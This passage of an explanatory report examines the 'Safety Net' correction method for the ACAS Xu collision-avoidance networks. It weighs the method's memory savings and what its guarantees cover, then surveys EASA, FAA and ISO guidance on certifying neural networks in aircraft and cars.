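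With the corrections, HCAS and VCAS both give the table's advisory at every grid point. Training took about 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS. Each system produces an advisory in less than a tenth of a millisecond on average on an ordinary workstation processor, while ACAS X updates its advice about once per second.

The researchers also compared network designs. Networks with three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons needed the fewest corrections, and ReLU did better than two newer activation functions. Networks trained to name only the best advisory also did better than those trained to reproduce the table's score for every advisory.

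In that comparison, the typical VCAS network needed corrections for a much smaller share of its grid points than the typical HCAS network. The final averages in the table show the opposite, so a few of the nine VCAS networks may account for most of the corrections. Christensen and colleagues think HCAS is harder to learn partly because its angles jump from 180 to −180 degrees, the same kind of jump that Bak and Tran suspected of contributing to a collision. Christensen's team suggests giving the networks the sine and cosine of each angle, which change smoothly.

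#### Is the Safety Net really smaller?

The HCAS system is about 860 times smaller than a 4 GiB table and the VCAS system about 18 times smaller, but that table is for a much larger system than either.

The fairer comparison is with a plain list of the advisories at the same grid points. The points follow a fixed order, so the list doesn't need to store their coordinates. With one byte per advisory, the list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than half the size of the corresponding Safety Net. It would also give the same advisories without a neural network.

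Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. But a plain list could also shrink to about 17 MiB, because half a byte can distinguish nine advisories. For these simplified systems, the study therefore shows that a Safety Net works, but not that it saves memory.

A full-size system might benefit more. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points per network, so even a list with one byte per point would take 1.2 GB per network. But if the networks again got 99.65% of the points right, each would need 4.2 million corrections. At 13 bytes per correction, the size they suggest for HCAS, the corrections for 40 networks would take about 2.2 GB. To fit in 512 MB, the system would need more accurate networks or more compact corrections. Christensen and colleagues describe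 their results as a demonstration of the method and warn against using them to predict the size of a real system.

#### What agreement with the table guarantees

The guarantee covers the grid points, but real encounters usually fall between them. HCAS has 41 grid values for the intruder's bearing, about nine degrees apart on average, which is roughly 1,600 feet sideways at a distance of 10,000 feet. The original table-based systems interpolate between neighbouring points, whereas the 2026 Safety Net uses the nearest one, so their advisories can differ between points.

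Rounding could also change the network's advisory on another processor, so engineers need to repeat the comparison on the hardware and software the aircraft will use.

Agreement with the table doesn't show that the table's advice prevents collisions. Bak and Tran's backward search could help check whether it does. Its proofs cover only systems that round their inputs, and a Safety Net already rounds its inputs.

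The method also needs a table of the correct answers for every input on a finite grid, and no such table exists for a pedestrian detector. The detector's developers could store corrections for the photographs it got wrong in tests, but a new photograph would almost never match a stored one.

### What certifiers accept as evidence

An aircraft or car maker must also convince others that its evidence is good enough. The rules for neural networks are still developing, and several of the main documents were unfinished in October 2026.

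| Document | Covers | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | aviation | guidance, March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | aviation | proposal, June 2026 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | aviation | proposal, November 2025 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | aviation | draft |
| ISO 21448 | road vehicles | standard, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | road vehicles | specification, December 2024 |

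#### European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft and their equipment in the EU. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. It therefore also expects evidence about the data, the training process and the conditions in which the system will operate.

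The agency's most recent finished guidance is Issue 02 of its Concept Paper. EASA (2026) invited comments on the proposed Issue 03 until 12 August. The new issue would extend the guidance to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. NPA 2025-07, a step towards formal rules, proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to individual areas of aviation.

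Companies can already apply for approval case by case. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains what EASA expects. Developers must test the network on independent data that reflect its real operating conditions, show that it tolerates small changes to its inputs, and give a numerical limit on how much worse it could perform on new data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, all work for aerospace companies that would benefit from a workable approval process.

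Christensen and colleagues note that statistical theory usually gives limits that are too loose to be useful for large networks. They argue that a Safety Net solves this problem because its error on the grid is exactly zero. They also argue that comparing every grid point with the table satisfies EASA's objectives for checking a network against its requirements, though this is their reading of the guidance and not a ruling by EASA.

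Formal proof is one way to meet some of these objectives. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite EASA's earlier guidance as support for using formal methods to check both the training process and the final network. EASA explored this with Collins Aerospace in the ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance) project, which published its report in April 2023.

The project studied a network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. EASA reports that formal methods could help check the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools needed further development to handle larger networks. The report doesn't recommend any particular tool.

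*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) replaces its original goal of proving stability and monotonicity for all inputs with a set of smaller properties around the test data. It checks these properties by combining a method that computes bounds with a simulation-based search for counterexamples. Because the properties are limited to regions around the test data, the proofs don't cover inputs far from it. The paper leaves it to future work to determine how well the smaller properties represent the original ones.

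A later EASA project, MLEAP, built on ForMuLA's results. EASA lists its use cases as speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection for maintenance, and collision avoidance for drones. Some of these are harder to specify than a bearing's remaining life, and only collision avoidance has a full table of answers to check against.

EASA's guidance also covers what happens after approval. Under Issue 02, EASA expects the system to indicate a confidence level for the network's output. The guidance includes monitoring the system's performance and operating conditions. These measures can help when the written requirements omit something, but an overconfident network may assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

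#### How critical may the network be?

Aviation standards assign each part a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure wouldn't affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept neural networks only at level C or below, and only if they don't continue learning in service.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with a specific low-risk product, a small network developed by Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It is rated level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins described the network's design, training data and operating conditions, and supplied test results. The company and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing requirements.

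The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a joint guideline that both authorities could adopt. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983, though it originally planned to publish it as AS6983. A presentation on a draft, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the guideline as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

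The first edition would cover networks up to level C that finish learning before they enter service. It takes a performance-based approach, in which requirements for the whole system determine how well the network must perform and which errors are acceptable, and the developer has to show that the network meets those limits. Much of this evidence is likely to come from tests, though a proof could support it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network.

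Runtime assurance could let a network limited to level C take part in a more critical function. Under ARP4754, the general guideline for developing aircraft systems, engineers take a system's design into account when they assign levels. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent parts both fail, it can be enough for one part to meet level A and the other level C. An engineer could therefore try to combine a level C network with a level A monitor and fallback.

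The argument fails if one fault can defeat both parts, as when the monitor relies on the network's own perception. Bezzecchi and colleagues also stress that a network doesn't get a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. The argument would be hard to apply to the system in A Safety Net, because no independent part checks the network's advisory when there is no stored correction. That system's safety case depends on the earlier comparison with the full table.

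#### Road vehicles

The main functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a pedestrian detector can miss someone even when every part works as designed. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise from limited performance or an incomplete specification.

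ISO 21448 assumes that engineers will not think of every dangerous situation in advance. It classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios directly and change the system or restrict its use where the risk is too high. They look for unknown ones with methods such as long road trials and varied simulations. The manufacturer must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A formal proof can support this argument, but the standard doesn't require one.

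For a pedestrian detector, known scenarios might include people crossing at night or stepping out from behind parked cars. A road trial might reveal that the detector misses people carrying large umbrellas. Engineers can then add this case to the known scenarios and test it directly. If a trial reveals nothing new, the detector may still fail in situations the trial didn't include.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on both of these standards and gives more specific guidance on AI in vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety requirements, the quality of training data, testing, and design measures that limit the effects of an AI component's errors. The manufacturer combines the evidence into an argument that the vehicle is safe enough. As with ISO 21448, this argument doesn't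 have to include a formal proof about the network.

Bensalem and colleagues complained in 2023 that the available standards gave only high-level principles and left engineers to choose the methods. ISO/PAS 8800, published the following year, covers AI in more detail but still doesn't define a pedestrian in a way that a verifier could use. A manufacturer can follow these standards using scenario tests, road trials and safeguards such as an independent radar, without proving that its detector recognises every pedestrian.
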